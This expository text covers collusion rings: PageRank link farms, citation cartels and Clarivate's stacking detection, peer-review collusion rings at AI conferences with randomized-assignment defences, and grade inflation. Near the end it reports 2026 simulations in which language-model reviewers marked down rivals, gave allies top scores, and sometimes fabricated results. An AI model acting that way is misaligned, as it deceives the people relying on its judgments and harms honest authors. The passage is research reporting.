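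Once some trust reaches a ring, the ring can multiply it just as before. To prevent this, Hopcroft and Sheldon propose scoring a page by how likely the surfer is to reach it before her next jump, regardless of how often she returns. A page's own links can't affect this probability, since she sees them only after she arrives. If she always jumps to a trusted page, fake identities can't raise it either.

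Real partners can still help each other a little. Suppose the surfer reaches Anna's page on 2% of her trips between jumps, and Ben's on a different 2%. If Anna and Ben now link only to each other, the surfer also reaches Anna's page on 85% of the trips that used to end with Ben, and vice versa, so each score rises to 3.7%. That multiplies their scores by 1.85, whereas under PageRank the same swap could have multiplied them by 6.7. The gain comes entirely from people who had honestly endorsed one of them.

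The trusted pages can also distort the scores. If all jumps lead to a single page, that page gets at least 15% of the total score whether it deserves it or not, and its neighbours benefit too. Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest calculating scores separately from several trusted pages and giving each page its lowest result, rescaled so that the scores still add up to 1. A page that scores highly only because it is close to one trusted page will get a lower score from the others. This removes most of the distortion but makes the ranking less secure. With $k$ trusted pages, the resources needed for spamming can fall by a factor of roughly $3k$. Their guarantee also requires a well-connected web, in which a surfer soon gets far away from where she started. It would not hold for a community with very few links from outside, even if its pages were excellent.

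### Where people differ from web pages

In these models a link counts the same whatever the reason for it, and belonging to a ring doesn't lower a page's score. People, however, can notice that Anna and Ben always praise each other, and stop listening to both. Search companies do something similar. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe staff who constantly look for spam, and the search engine drops the spam pages they find. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel write that link farms are fairly easy to recognise from their pattern of links (in Davison, ed., 2005, *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*).

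Gyöngyi and colleagues admit that sites that keep linking to each other may be useful to each other, and that such a cluster is generally hard to tell apart from a ring. Mishne and colleagues were more worried about spam comments on blogs, where spammers take prestige from honest pages without needing a ring. Search engines had just introduced a tag that lets a blog's owner mark a link as untrusted, but many bloggers did not intend to use it, partly because it would also weaken the honest links between blogs.

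A bigger difference is that Anna can't invent a hundred colleagues, because the manager would expect to meet them. The results about sybils (fake identities) are therefore too pessimistic for an office. They apply much better to online accounts, and probably also to AI systems that anyone can copy.

The formula is too optimistic in another way. Web pages have to divide their score among their links, so an extra link makes the others worth less, but Anna can praise ten people as warmly as one. If each page passed 85% of its score to every page it linked to, without dividing it, three pages that all linked to one another would each receive 1.7 times their own score in every round, and their scores would grow without limit. The limit of 6.7 therefore depends on endorsements being scarce, as votes are. When endorsements are as plentiful as compliments usually are, people have to discount them,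 and the result looks like tacit inflation.

The models also describe a single moment, whereas people deal with each other repeatedly and remember past dealings. Paul Christiano (2016) complains that many reputation systems are safe only because their operators keep the rules secret, avoid high stakes or use extra information to spot cheats. His protocol, in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, is for people who must regularly decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the harm that each malicious or incompetent user can do, even in a game where players do each other favours and can barely tell whether they have received one. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups whose tastes are incompatible, so users don't all have to accept the same list of trusted people.

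A link farm needs the search engine to send it visitors, so shunning and low scores hurt it. They would have little effect on a poetry circle that funds itself.

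## Citation rings among journals and researchers

People judged scientific papers by how many other papers cited them before the web existed, and Google's founders adapted the idea to rank web pages. A citation, like a link, takes almost no effort to make. Docampo's *The Dark World of Citation Cartels* describes citations as a currency on which academic careers now depend. Researchers and editors therefore have a reason to trade them, and some have formed groups that cite one another to raise their counts, much as link farms do with links.

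### How a few hundred citations move an impact factor

The best-known score for a journal is its *impact factor*, roughly the number of citations that an average recent paper in it receives in a year. A data company, Clarivate, publishes the scores every June in its Journal Citation Reports. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the rule, which for 2025 is

$$\text{impact factor} = \frac{C}{N}$$

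where $C$ is the number of citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024, and $N$ is the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. Every citation counts the same, whoever makes it, so a ring needs no prestige of its own. A paper also doesn't have to divide its endorsement, as a web page does under PageRank. Its four-hundredth reference is worth as much as its first.

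Arranging $k$ extra citations raises a journal's impact factor by $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of articles the citations are averaged over, and $N$ is often small. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, worked through a case on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2012). The journal Cell Transplantation had an impact factor of 6.204 for 2010, but it would have been 4.082 without 541 citations from two review articles in other journals. Those two articles supplied roughly a third of all the citations that counted. The gain was about 2.12, so $N$ was about $541/2.12$, or 255.

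The longer of the two papers appeared in Medical Science Monitor. It cited 490 papers, and 445 of them came from Cell Transplantation, all from 2008 or 2009, the only years that counted toward the journal's next impact factor. Of the other 45, 44 were recent papers in Medical Science Monitor. Three of the four authors were editors of Cell Transplantation. The publication fee was $1,100, or about $2.50 for each citation to Cell Transplantation.

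### Four Brazilian journals

Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva edited Clinics, a medical journal in São Paulo. From 2009, he and several other Brazilian editors published articles with hundreds of references to papers in one another's journals. He later said openly that they did this to raise the journals' impact factors, according to a Nature report quoted by Retraction Watch, a blog about retracted papers and publishing misconduct.

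In one of these articles, published in Clinics in 2011, Rocha-e-Silva and a co-author summarised 80 recent papers from five Brazilian journals, sorted under medical headings. The next issue had a similar survey of research on the heart, blood and lungs. Both looked like a service to readers. Clinics later retracted both, describing them in its notices as inadequate reviews with no original results.

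Thomson Reuters, which published the impact factor at the time, already penalised journals that cited themselves too much. The editors got around this by never citing the journal in which an article appeared. If Anna and Ben edit different journals and each writes an article citing the other's journal, neither journal has a suspicious rate of self-citation.

The trade had other advantages. Citing Ben's journal doesn't lower the impact factor of Anna's, though it could lower her journal's ranking if both were in the same speciality. But of the four journals that Thomson Reuters penalised, one specialised in lungs and another in orthopaedics, so they probably weren't close rivals. Each editor could also check that the others had kept the bargain, because references are published.

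On 19 June 2013, Thomson Reuters revealed that it had written a program to find concentrated bursts of citations from one journal to another, a pattern it called *citation stacking*. It withheld the impact factors of 14 journals for a year because of stacking. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Punishment for citation stacking* names the four Brazilian ones as Clinics, Jornal Brasileiro de Pneumologia, Revista da Associação Médica Brasileira and Acta Ortopédica Brasileira. Rocha-e-Silva, the editor of Clinics, lost his post in July. The editors of the other three kept theirs, and he said that a few more journals had taken part but escaped punishment.

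Abel Packer, who directs the online library that hosts the journals, found the affair regrettable because they were good journals. Rocha-e-Silva blamed Capes, the government agency that evaluates Brazilian graduate programmes, for relying so heavily on impact factors that editors felt pressed to raise them. Packer also complained that assessors used the impact factor indiscriminately. The editors depended for their reward on outside assessors rather than on each other's admiration. This should have been a safeguard, but the assessors counted citations without examining where they came from.

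### Mathematicians who cite their colleagues

Researchers can form a ring without an editor's help. *Citation manipulation found to be rife in math* (Catanzaro, 2024), an article in the journal Science, describes such rings in a passage quoted by the blogger Simanaitis (2024). Cliques of mathematicians in China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere wrote low-quality papers that repeatedly cited their colleagues' work. Their universities then produced more highly cited mathematics papers a year than Stanford or Princeton, although some of these universities did not seem to have a mathematics department. The evidence was an unpublished analysis that Science had seen.

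In this case, the prize for researchers and their universities was a place near the top of the citation counts. Clarivate publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, based on the most-cited 1% of papers in each field and year. Mathematicians publish relatively few papers, so the top 1% has few places and a busy clique can fill many of them. In Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025), David Pendlebury of Clarivate says that a single topic came to dominate mathematics on the list, with "all the markings of people gaming".

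Other mathematicians do not seem to have been fooled. Államtudományi Hírlevél's *Citation cartels*, a Hungarian teaching note based on the Science story, quotes a complaint about people whose supporting papers no serious mathematician would read and whose institutions nobody in mathematics recognised. The ring had not won the field's respect, but it needed only citations, which any paper in an indexed journal could provide.

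In 2023, Clarivate dropped mathematics from its Highly Cited Researchers list, so for two years even the best mathematicians could not be listed in their own field. The field returned in 2025 with 65 names. By then, Clarivate was screening all fields more thoroughly for signs such as excessive citation within a group, implausibly many publications, or retractions for misconduct. It also ignored highly cited papers by people it had excluded the year before, so these papers no longer took up places in the top 1%. In total, it excluded 2,400 researchers, compared with 500 in 2022.

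For mathematics, Clarivate also consulted Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo. He and his colleagues had developed an algorithm that weights a citation by the quality of its source, much as PageRank weights links. He ran it on Clarivate's nominees, and the two methods agreed. This is some evidence that the 65 belong there, but by checking only the nominees, he couldn't find deserving mathematicians whom Clarivate had overlooked.

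### How investigators find a ring

Clarivate has separate tests for the two kinds of distortion. For self-citation, it measures what share of the citations in $C$ come from the journal itself, and how far the journal would move in its category's ranking without them. In the 2025 release, the Russian journal Media Education had supplied 92% of these citations itself. Since 2020, Clarivate has also examined what share of a journal's outgoing citations go to itself.

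For stacking, it calls the citing journal the donor and the cited journal the recipient. It measures how much of the recipient's $C$ comes from the donor, and how many of the donor's citations fall in the two years that count. It also looks for single articles that cite almost nothing but the recipient. New journals are exempt, since all their papers are recent.

Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) includes an example. Applied Organometallic Chemistry provided 17% of the citations in the impact factor of another journal, Chemical Methodologies, and 87% of its citations to that journal were to papers from the two years that the impact factor covers. Both journals lost their impact factors. The publisher of Chemical Methodologies attributed the citations to overlap between the journals' subjects and denied any ties to Applied Organometallic Chemistry.

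The main difficulty in testing for citation rings is that journals in the same field naturally cite each other a lot. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, try to allow for this with an algorithm called CIDRE. It estimates how many citations one journal would give another if only their sizes and fields mattered, then looks for pairs whose citations greatly exceed the estimate. It defines a field as a group of journals with similar citation patterns between 2000 and 2019.

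The estimate for citations from journal $i$ to journal $j$ is

$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{S} \cdot \frac{t_j}{T} \cdot \Lambda$$

Here $s_i/S$ is journal $i$'s share of the citations its field gives, $t_j/T$ is journal $j$'s share of the citations its field receives, and $\Lambda$ is the number of citations from $i$'s field to $j$'s. Suppose both journals belong to a field whose journals cite one another 8,000 times a year. If Anna's journal gives 5% of the field's citations and Ben's receives 2%, the estimate is $0.05 \times 0.02 \times 8{,}000 = 8$ citations, so 60 would be far too many to attribute to chance.

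CIDRE keeps a connection only if it passes a strict statistical test and more than half of the citations go to papers from the previous two years. It then gives each journal two scores: the share of its outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other members of the group, and the share of its incoming citations that are excessive and come from other members. Starting with every journal in the group, the algorithm removes those with both scores below 15%, recalculates the scores, and repeats until no more journals drop out. Any remaining connected set with more than 50 citations between its members counts as an anomalous group.

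Analyzing groups of journals, rather than pairs, helps detect larger rings. Suppose eight journals each get 5% of their citations from each of the other seven. No pair looks alarming, but every journal gets 35% of its citations from the ring.

Kojaku and colleagues ran the CIDRE algorithm on 48,821 journals and found 184 anomalous groups between 2010 and 2019. They compared these with 22 groups of journals that the Journal Citation Reports had suspended for citation stacking. CIDRE found 12 of the 22 (one caption in the paper gives 11), ten of them before the suspension. Standard network-clustering algorithms found none, because they mostly grouped journals by scientific field.

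The groups that CIDRE missed usually had fewer citations among their members. Some were also missed because of gaps in the database. For example, it lacked the two retracted review articles behind one of the earliest known rings, and CIDRE found that ring once the researchers added them.

It is harder to say how many of CIDRE's alarms are false, because 159 of the 184 groups had never been suspended and there is no independent record of which were rings. In 93 of them, a single paper or author provided more than a fifth of the citations within the group. One of these papers was an annual bibliography in the Keats-Shelley Journal, with references filling 40 of its 42 pages. Without it, the impact factors of seven literary journals would have been at least 57% lower, but compiling a bibliography is not collusion. In 26 other groups, two journals shared at least one editor. Kojaku and colleagues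 therefore present CIDRE as an aid to expert judgement and warn against using it to make decisions automatically.

### The penalties, year by year

Clarivate, like Thomson Reuters before it, usually withholds a journal's impact factor for one year. The journal remains in the index, but it may lose submissions, since many institutions judge researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. These are the numbers for recent years:

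| Release | Journals that lost their impact factor |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |
| 2026 | 8 |

The figures up to 2024 come from Retraction Watch (2024), the next from Retraction Watch (2025) and the last from Delgado (2026), in *Sesión D5*, a training session on Clarivate's reports. Most of the penalties are for self-citation. Of the 20 journals that lost their impact factors in 2025, only four lost them for stacking, and those four formed two pairs.

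Wider coverage explains part of the jump in 2024. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the company had added 7,200 journals from two indexes, one for the arts and humanities and one for emerging journals. These journals got their first impact factors in 2023, according to Delgado's slides, but Clarivate penalised only four that year. The emerging journals were not ranked until 2024, and one of the self-citation tests depends on rankings, which may be why the penalties came a year later.

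The number of penalties fell by more than half from 2025 to 2026. Coverage can't explain the drop, because it grew from 22,249 journals (Clarivate, 2025) to 22,643. The 20 journals penalized in 2025 were fewer than one in a thousand of those covered. The record number of exclusions came much earlier. Palmer (2013), in *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation*, counted 66 in the year of the Brazilian case, from a far smaller index.

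The numbers are weak evidence that cheating has declined since then, because the rules have changed and the counts depend on where Clarivate sets its thresholds. They also leave out journals that Clarivate removes from its index completely. Cureus, a very large medical journal, lost its impact factor that way because of concerns about the quality of its articles.

### Small fields that cite themselves

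Some of the penalised journals may have done nothing wrong. In 2018, Clarivate withheld the impact factors of three journals on the history of economic thought. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), one of them, History of Economic Ideas, provided 56% of the citations counted in the second journal's impact factor and 64% of those counted in the third's. More than 85% of its citations to each journal fell within the two-year window used to calculate the impact factor.

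Historians of economics replied in the comments that nearly all of these citations came from one article, a survey of what journals in the field had published in 2015 and 2016. The field is tiny, with one or two hundred scholars at its annual conferences, and its journals receive few citations, so any thorough survey would account for a large share of them. Nicola Giocoli, who edited History of Economic Ideas, wrote that the two recipients were not responsible for it. Another commenter asked why Clarivate hadn't simply left that article out of the calculation.

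The survey was very similar in form to the one that Rocha-e-Silva published in Clinics. Both reviewed recent papers in a handful of related journals and gave those journals a burst of citations in the years that counted toward their impact factors. We know that the Brazilian surveys were part of a deal mainly because Rocha-e-Silva said so. Citation data could show that both surveys were unusual, but to tell them apart, someone would have had to read them or find out how they came about.

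Activities, Adaptation & Aging, which Clarivate penalised in 2024, published only 17 articles in 2021 and 18 in 2022, so 35 citations were enough to raise its impact factor by a whole point. Its editor suspected that the journal's own introductions to its issues were largely responsible for the penalty. Robert Mendelsohn's journal, Climate Change Economics, lost its impact factor because too many of its citations came from an environmental science journal, which Clarivate thought odd for an economics journal. Mendelsohn replied that climate economics should be linked to natural science, and said he would not change his citation policy.

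Clarivate generally responds that it accuses nobody. Its guide states that nobody should influence an impact factor, by accident or on purpose, and that a distorted figure misleads readers either way. Clarivate notifies publishers before each release and considers appeals based on data. Since 2020, it has compared each journal's self-citation with that of other journals in the same subject category, to allow for different citation habits across disciplines.

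If one survey more than doubled a journal's impact factor, the number is misleading and readers are better off without it, whatever the authors intended. But outsiders are likely to treat a missing impact factor as a mark of guilt, and a one-year ban does more harm than a corrected figure would. Comparing journals within a category doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Clarivate has 254 categories for all of scholarship, so a speciality with two hundred people will usually share one with much larger fields.

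### Whether penalties stop rings

Penalties change behaviour. CIDRE had detected seven of the suspended groups for several years before their suspension, but none of the groups more than a year afterwards. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that journals cite themselves far less once they return to the rankings. This drop doesn't prove they were guilty, because honest editors have the same reason to cut back. Giocoli, for example, considered giving future surveys a title that would let Clarivate's algorithm identify and exclude them.

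Rings can also adapt, as the Brazilian editors did when they avoided citing their own journals. Clarivate does not publish its exact thresholds, but when Kojaku and colleagues wrote, every recipient it had suspended for stacking had got at least 15% of its citations from the donors. A ring that stays just below 15% can still raise a member's impact factor by $0.15/0.85$, or about 18%. The Scholarly Kitchen found from past cases that a journal could multiply its impact factor almost fivefold, reach first place in its category and still escape suspension.

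One case that went unpunished for years involved the International Journal of Surgery. It had published guidelines for reporting surgical cases, and two related journals required their authors to cite them. In 2019, those two journals cited the guidelines 483 times, and without those citations the International Journal of Surgery's impact factor would have been 20% lower. One of the guidelines' authors was the managing and executive editor of both that journal and one of the other two. Citations to a new version of the guidelines began to count towards the impact factor just as citations to the old one stopped counting. CIDRE flagged the group, but Clarivate reported no stacking in that year's data. In March 2026, Retraction Watch published an investigation of the practice, and a week later Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from a collection of surgery journals that included the International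 Journal of Surgery.

CIDRE also flagged a group of crystallography journals where nearly all the excess citations went to one paper. Two of the journals required authors to cite it if they used the software it described, which is common in the field. The effect on the recipient's impact factor was about the same, 22%, but the citations had an obvious honest explanation. Only someone who knew both fields could decide which group deserved a closer look. People with such knowledge have prompted several discoveries. Davis, for example, began investigating Cell Transplantation partly because a concerned scientist tipped him off.

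Such people are scarce, and they don't always succeed. In June 2024, Alexander Magazinov wrote to Applied Organometallic Chemistry to ask how one person had received at least 809 citations from six of its articles. The journal lost its impact factor a year later, and its publisher, Wiley, then said that an internal investigation had found no integrity problems.

Assessors could also reduce the reward for trading citations. A commenter on Davis's post pointed out that the long review in Medical Science Monitor gave Cell Transplantation 445 citations, but gave each of the 445 papers only one. If universities and agencies judged researchers by their own papers and ignored the journal's average, most of the benefit would disappear. But this wouldn't have stopped the mathematicians, who were already collecting citations for particular people. To catch them, assessors would have to check who was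 citing them or read the papers.

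## Reviewers who accept each other's papers

In peer review, a few researchers from the same field are supposed to read each submission and recommend whether to publish it. This should be harder to cheat than a citation count, but most reviewers also have their own papers under review. If friends can get assigned to review each other's papers, they can trade acceptances.

### How papers reach reviewers

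Computer scientists publish much of their work at yearly conferences. The one run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers in 2026, as Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, report. Software does this. It first scores every pair of reviewer and paper between 0 and 1, according to how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's past work. Reviewers also look through titles and abstracts and bid on the papers they would like to review. AAAI combined the two with the formula

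$$S = t^{\,b}$$

where $t$ is the text score and $b$ depends on the bid. It is 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". Since $t$ is at most 1, a smaller exponent gives a higher score.

Suppose Anna and Ben are computer scientists, and Anna's text score for Ben's paper is 0.5. An eager bid raises it to 0.84, which puts her ahead of a stranger who scores 0.8 and didn't bid. The software then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. It must give each paper enough reviewers, give no reviewer too many papers, and respect declared conflicts of interest.

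Bids are useful because reviewers' own sense of which papers they can judge is often more accurate than a text score. Bids also have a lot of influence on assignments. Of the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid in 2026, more than half received only papers they had bid on. Author names are hidden, but Ben can tell Anna the title of his paper.

### The ring that Littman described

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who had helped organise several large conferences, described such a ring in 2021 in the magazine Communications of the ACM. The members told one another the titles of their papers, concealed their connections and bid on each other's work. They wrote very positive reviews of the papers they were assigned. They occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Some changed their names on the conference website while reviewers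 discussed the papers, perhaps to avoid a reputation outside the ring for supporting weak work.

The program chairs, who run the conference, discovered the ring and spent "countless hours" documenting it. Littman did not name the conference because he thought naming names could do more harm than good, so outsiders can't check the evidence. Nobody knows how common collusion rings are, but Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that he wrote after three conferences in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and that many more scholars then contacted him with similar stories.

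Some people join collusion rings reluctantly. Littman wanted to encourage people to leave rings in which senior researchers had trapped them. He had learned of a junior researcher who may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible ring.

The conferences he knew accepted only 15% to 25% of papers, and their decisions depended partly on luck. In 2014, one large conference had two committees judge the same tenth of its submissions, and each committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. When decisions are this uncertain, one friendly reviewer can determine whether a paper gets in, and a mediocre paper that is accepted doesn't look suspicious.

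### Random assignment with a cap

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a defence that works without identifying any colluders. The conference sets a cap $q$ on the chance that any reviewer gets any given paper. The software then calculates a probability $F_{rp}$ for each reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, instead of choosing the assignment directly:

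$$\max \sum_{r,p} S_{rp}F_{rp} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le F_{rp} \le q, \quad \sum_r F_{rp} = 3, \quad \sum_p F_{rp} \le 6$$

The two sums ensure that each paper gets three reviewers and that nobody reviews more than six papers. With a cap of one half, every paper needs at least six possible reviewers for its three places.

Next, the software turns the probabilities into an assignment. It looks for loops of undecided pairs and tosses one coin for each loop, because a separate toss for each pair could leave one paper with five reviewers and another with none. Suppose Ben and Carla each have a half chance of getting Anna's paper and a half chance of getting Dev's. A single toss can give Anna's paper to Ben and Dev's to Carla, or the other way round, so both papers get a reviewer and both reviewers get a paper. The software repeats this until it has settled every pair.

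The cap holds however eagerly people bid. If Anna and Ben are counting on reviewing each other, each succeeds at most half the time. If the draws are independent, both succeed at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

of the time. When both are right at the cap, exactly one of them succeeds half the time, so a one-sided favour is still quite likely. The loops can also link the two draws. The method caps each pair of reviewer and paper separately, so strictly it guarantees only that both succeed at most half the time.

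Jecmen and colleagues tested randomised assignment on data reconstructed from a 2018 conference with 911 papers. With a cap of one half, the assignment kept 90.8% of the highest possible total score, though that score is only an estimate, computed by software, of how well reviewers and papers match. Saveski and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), used data from two venues that had randomised their assignments, and found that this lowered the quality of reviews only marginally. They judged quality by how expert and confident the reviewers said they were, so the effect on verdicts could be different.

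The cap gives less protection against larger rings. If six friends each have a 50% chance of getting Anna's paper, they can fill all three places. The software can keep people from the same institution off the same paper with little downside, but it can't separate friends whose connection isn't in its data.

The cap also has to be low. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026), Cui's team tested a cap of 0.9, under which Anna and Ben could both succeed 81% of the time if the draws were independent. In a simulated conference with 20,000 papers, this cap alone left 86 cases of two people reviewing each other's papers after bidding on them, the same number as with no cap. For the real conference in 2026, the team therefore added a penalty for such swaps. The new method produced no swaps in the first phase of reviewing, compared with the 950 the old one would have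 produced, and kept 97.2% of the highest possible score. Many of the 950 would probably have been innocent, since people in a small field want to read each other's work.

AAAI (2026) told its members in August 2026 that it had received evidence of people arranging swaps outside the bidding system. For its next conference, it banned swaps based on mutual bids from the main assignment and promised to audit the reviews in any remaining swaps. Offenders could be banned for several years. Banning direct swaps doesn't prevent rings of three or more, whether among reviewers or web pages. Boehmer and colleagues studied how to prevent these larger rings as well in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021).

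### Deals between strangers

Some of these arrangements now begin with public posts asking strangers to become "bidding teammates". In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) argue that we should expect such deals to fail. Suppose Anna has received Ben's paper to review. Writing a glowing review takes effort and carries some risk of punishment. She wants a glowing review of her own paper in return, but Ben decides that separately. Whatever he does, she is better off reviewing honestly, and the same is true for him. This holds however much a publication is worth to them, so two strangers who deal with each other only once have no reason to make such a deal.

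But there is a new deadline every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and the online groups where people find partners remember who kept their word. A deal can then last if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\kappa + e}{v} + \frac{c}{\rho v}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight Anna gives to the next round, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. Receiving a favourable review is worth $v$ to her. She loses $e$ in effort and $\kappa$ in expected punishment by giving one, and $c$ by using up a bid. The bid gets her the paper with probability $\rho$.

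Language models make such deals easier to sustain by reducing $e$, the effort of writing a convincing review. In a simulated population of 20,000, the share of people who could sustain a deal rose from 68% to 92% when this effort fell from 40% to 8% of the value of a favourable review.

Random assignment lowers $\rho$, which makes a deal less worthwhile. Xing and Brian point out that it also stops partners from checking on each other. If Ben doesn't get Anna's paper, she can't tell whether he forgot his promise or lost the draw. For the strongest form of collusion they simulated, random assignment cut the chance of getting the intended paper from 67% to 31%. A partner who always bids would miss out three times in a row about 33% of the time, up from 3%. Anna would have to forgive so many misses that Ben could stop bidding without her noticing. This works like a secret ballot, and the effect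 should be weaker between old friends, who trust each other for other reasons.

### Finding rings in the bids

Conferences could also search the bids for rings. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues tested this in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), using one set of bids from a real 2021 conference with 526 papers and another that was largely synthetic. They assumed that everyone in the data was honest and then planted their own rings. They ran several algorithms, including one that had caught fake followers on Twitter, to find groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often.

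Honest reviewers often bid on each other's papers, just as members of a collusion ring do. In the data from the real conference, where the researchers had to reconstruct who wrote what, 1,113 pairs of reviewers had bid on each other's papers. In 13 groups of six, each member had bid on papers by all the others. If a conference punished people for this pattern, most of those punished would be innocent.

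When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm produced a group that overlapped with the true ring by more than 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. Larger rings that bid this way were easier to find. The best algorithm reached an overlap of about 80% for rings of 14 and found rings of 18 almost perfectly. But colluders could escape all the algorithms and still get to review up to 30% of their partners' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

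These tests used only bids and authorship. Program chairs can also read the reviews, compare the papers with each reviewer's past work, and listen to informants, whose reports led AAAI to act in 2026.

### Simulated conferences

Researchers published several simulations of reviewer rings in 2026. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 140 reviewers, each with the publication record of a real researcher, who judged 100 invented papers. They ran the same conference with honest reviewers and with some authors colluding in rings of two or three. The share of targeted papers reviewed by at least one ring partner was 28% to 30% when everyone was honest and 72% to 77% when the rings colluded. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher out of ten than honest reviewers of the same papers did.

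Collusion hardly changed the overall quality of the papers selected. Even with about half of the authors colluding, the reviewers' top 30 included 22.9 of the 30 best papers on average, compared with 23.0 before. Xing and Brian found much the same in a simulated conference with 6,000 papers. Belonging to a colluding pair raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers used the strongest strategy, they displaced 70 papers by honest authors, but mostly replaced them with papers of nearly equal quality. The average quality of a conference's papers is therefore almost no help in detecting collusion rings, and the harm falls on honest authors whose papers were close to the acceptance threshold.

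In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 6,660 conferences to study the effects of growth and new rules. Their numerical agents write and review papers, and each tries to get as many papers accepted as possible. Growth protects a conference from collusion if the software ignores bids and assigns papers at random. With four reviewers per paper, an author with 19 allies among 10,000 reviewers can expect only $4 \times 19/9{,}999 = 0.0076$ allies per paper. A ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion.

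Bidding removes this protection. If the software grants each ally's bid with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one of $m$ allies gets the paper is at least

$$1-(1-\pi)^m$$

however many reviewers there are. For 19 allies and $\pi = 0.3$, this is 99.9%, and the ring got 71.0% of its papers accepted through collusion. That is probably too high for a real conference, because the simulation handled the ring's bids before filling any other places. To keep the chance below 10%, $\pi$ would have to be under 0.55%. A cap could enforce this, but the software would have to spread each paper's four places over more than 700 possible reviewers, and few papers have that many experts.

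Some conferences now also restrict who may review. ICLR, one of the largest, will count only people with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers in 2027. Li and colleagues tested a similar rule in a simulation. It made little difference when everyone was honest, but when reviewers could mark down their rivals, agents who started out qualified got 0.316 papers accepted per round, compared with 0.287 for the others. Rings add to the problem because any place an outsider loses may go to one of the ring's members. As the simulated field grew from 500 to 2,000 agents, established authors led newcomers by 0.9 percentage points in acceptance rate if everyone was honest, and by 2.7 if collusion and sabotage were both possible.

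### What simulated reviewers can show about people

Li and colleagues also ran 90 conferences in which language models made the decisions. Each had 50 agents, and in some of them the instructions told ten agents that they belonged to one of two informal alliances of five. Reviewers could give an honest score, mark down a rival or, in an alliance, give an ally the top score. They knew that a false score had a 1% chance of an audit, followed by a suspension. This is how often they marked down a rival when they had the chance:

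| Model | Outside the alliances | Members told to count allies' papers too | Members told to count only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

Members who counted their allies' papers had a reason to harm outsiders. Those who counted only their own papers had no more reason than anyone else, but they still harmed outsiders more often, while numerical agents with the same goal did not. Being told that they belonged to a group seems to have been enough to make the language models more hostile to outsiders. The models also gave their allies the top score about 95% of the time, even when only their own papers counted, though they may have expected the favour back in a later round.

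Simulations like these can show what an assignment rule does if reviewers behave in a certain way, but not how many people would behave that way. The researchers put the agents into rings and listed cheating among the options, whereas a human reviewer has to think of it, find a partner and risk the contempt of colleagues. The two models also differed widely in how often they cheated in other ways. As authors, the DeepSeek agents fabricated results in less than 1% of their papers and the Qwen agents in more than half. The numerical agents did so in 3.3%, which Li and colleagues say is in line with surveys of scientists, so neither model is a good stand-in for people.

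There is a little evidence that human reviewers act strategically. Jecmen and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Balietti and colleagues (2016) in which people did so when they competed with those they were judging. Evidence about rings is harder to get because few conferences release reviewers' bids. The real conference in the detection study did, but reviewers could keep their bids out of the data, and the researchers expected any colluders to have done so.

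## Grades, with and without outside examiners

Reviewers who trade acceptances have to rely on each other to keep their word, but teachers can raise marks on their own because nearly everyone involved wants them to be high. Students want jobs, teachers want full courses, and colleges want successful graduates. Sellers' ratings in online markets rise for similar reasons. Inflated grades mostly harm employers and the best students, because employers can no longer tell graduates apart.

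This is tacit inflation, and the people responsible often dislike it. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, discussed his grading with the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. As an undergraduate he got a B that he took as a sign not to pursue physics, so he knows how useful a lower grade can be. But he now gives many more A's than he used to, and calls himself "a culprit of grade inflation but not because I'm acting in bad faith". If he went back to the grades he gave ten years ago, students would avoid his courses and Harvard's overall grades would hardly change.

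### How the A became Harvard's usual grade

In October 2025, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education reported in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* that A's made up 24% of all grades at the university in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025 (Claybaugh, 2025). About half of the teachers who answered her survey said they could not give students the grades they had earned. She had chosen people who could speak for others, such as directors of undergraduate studies, rather than a random sample.

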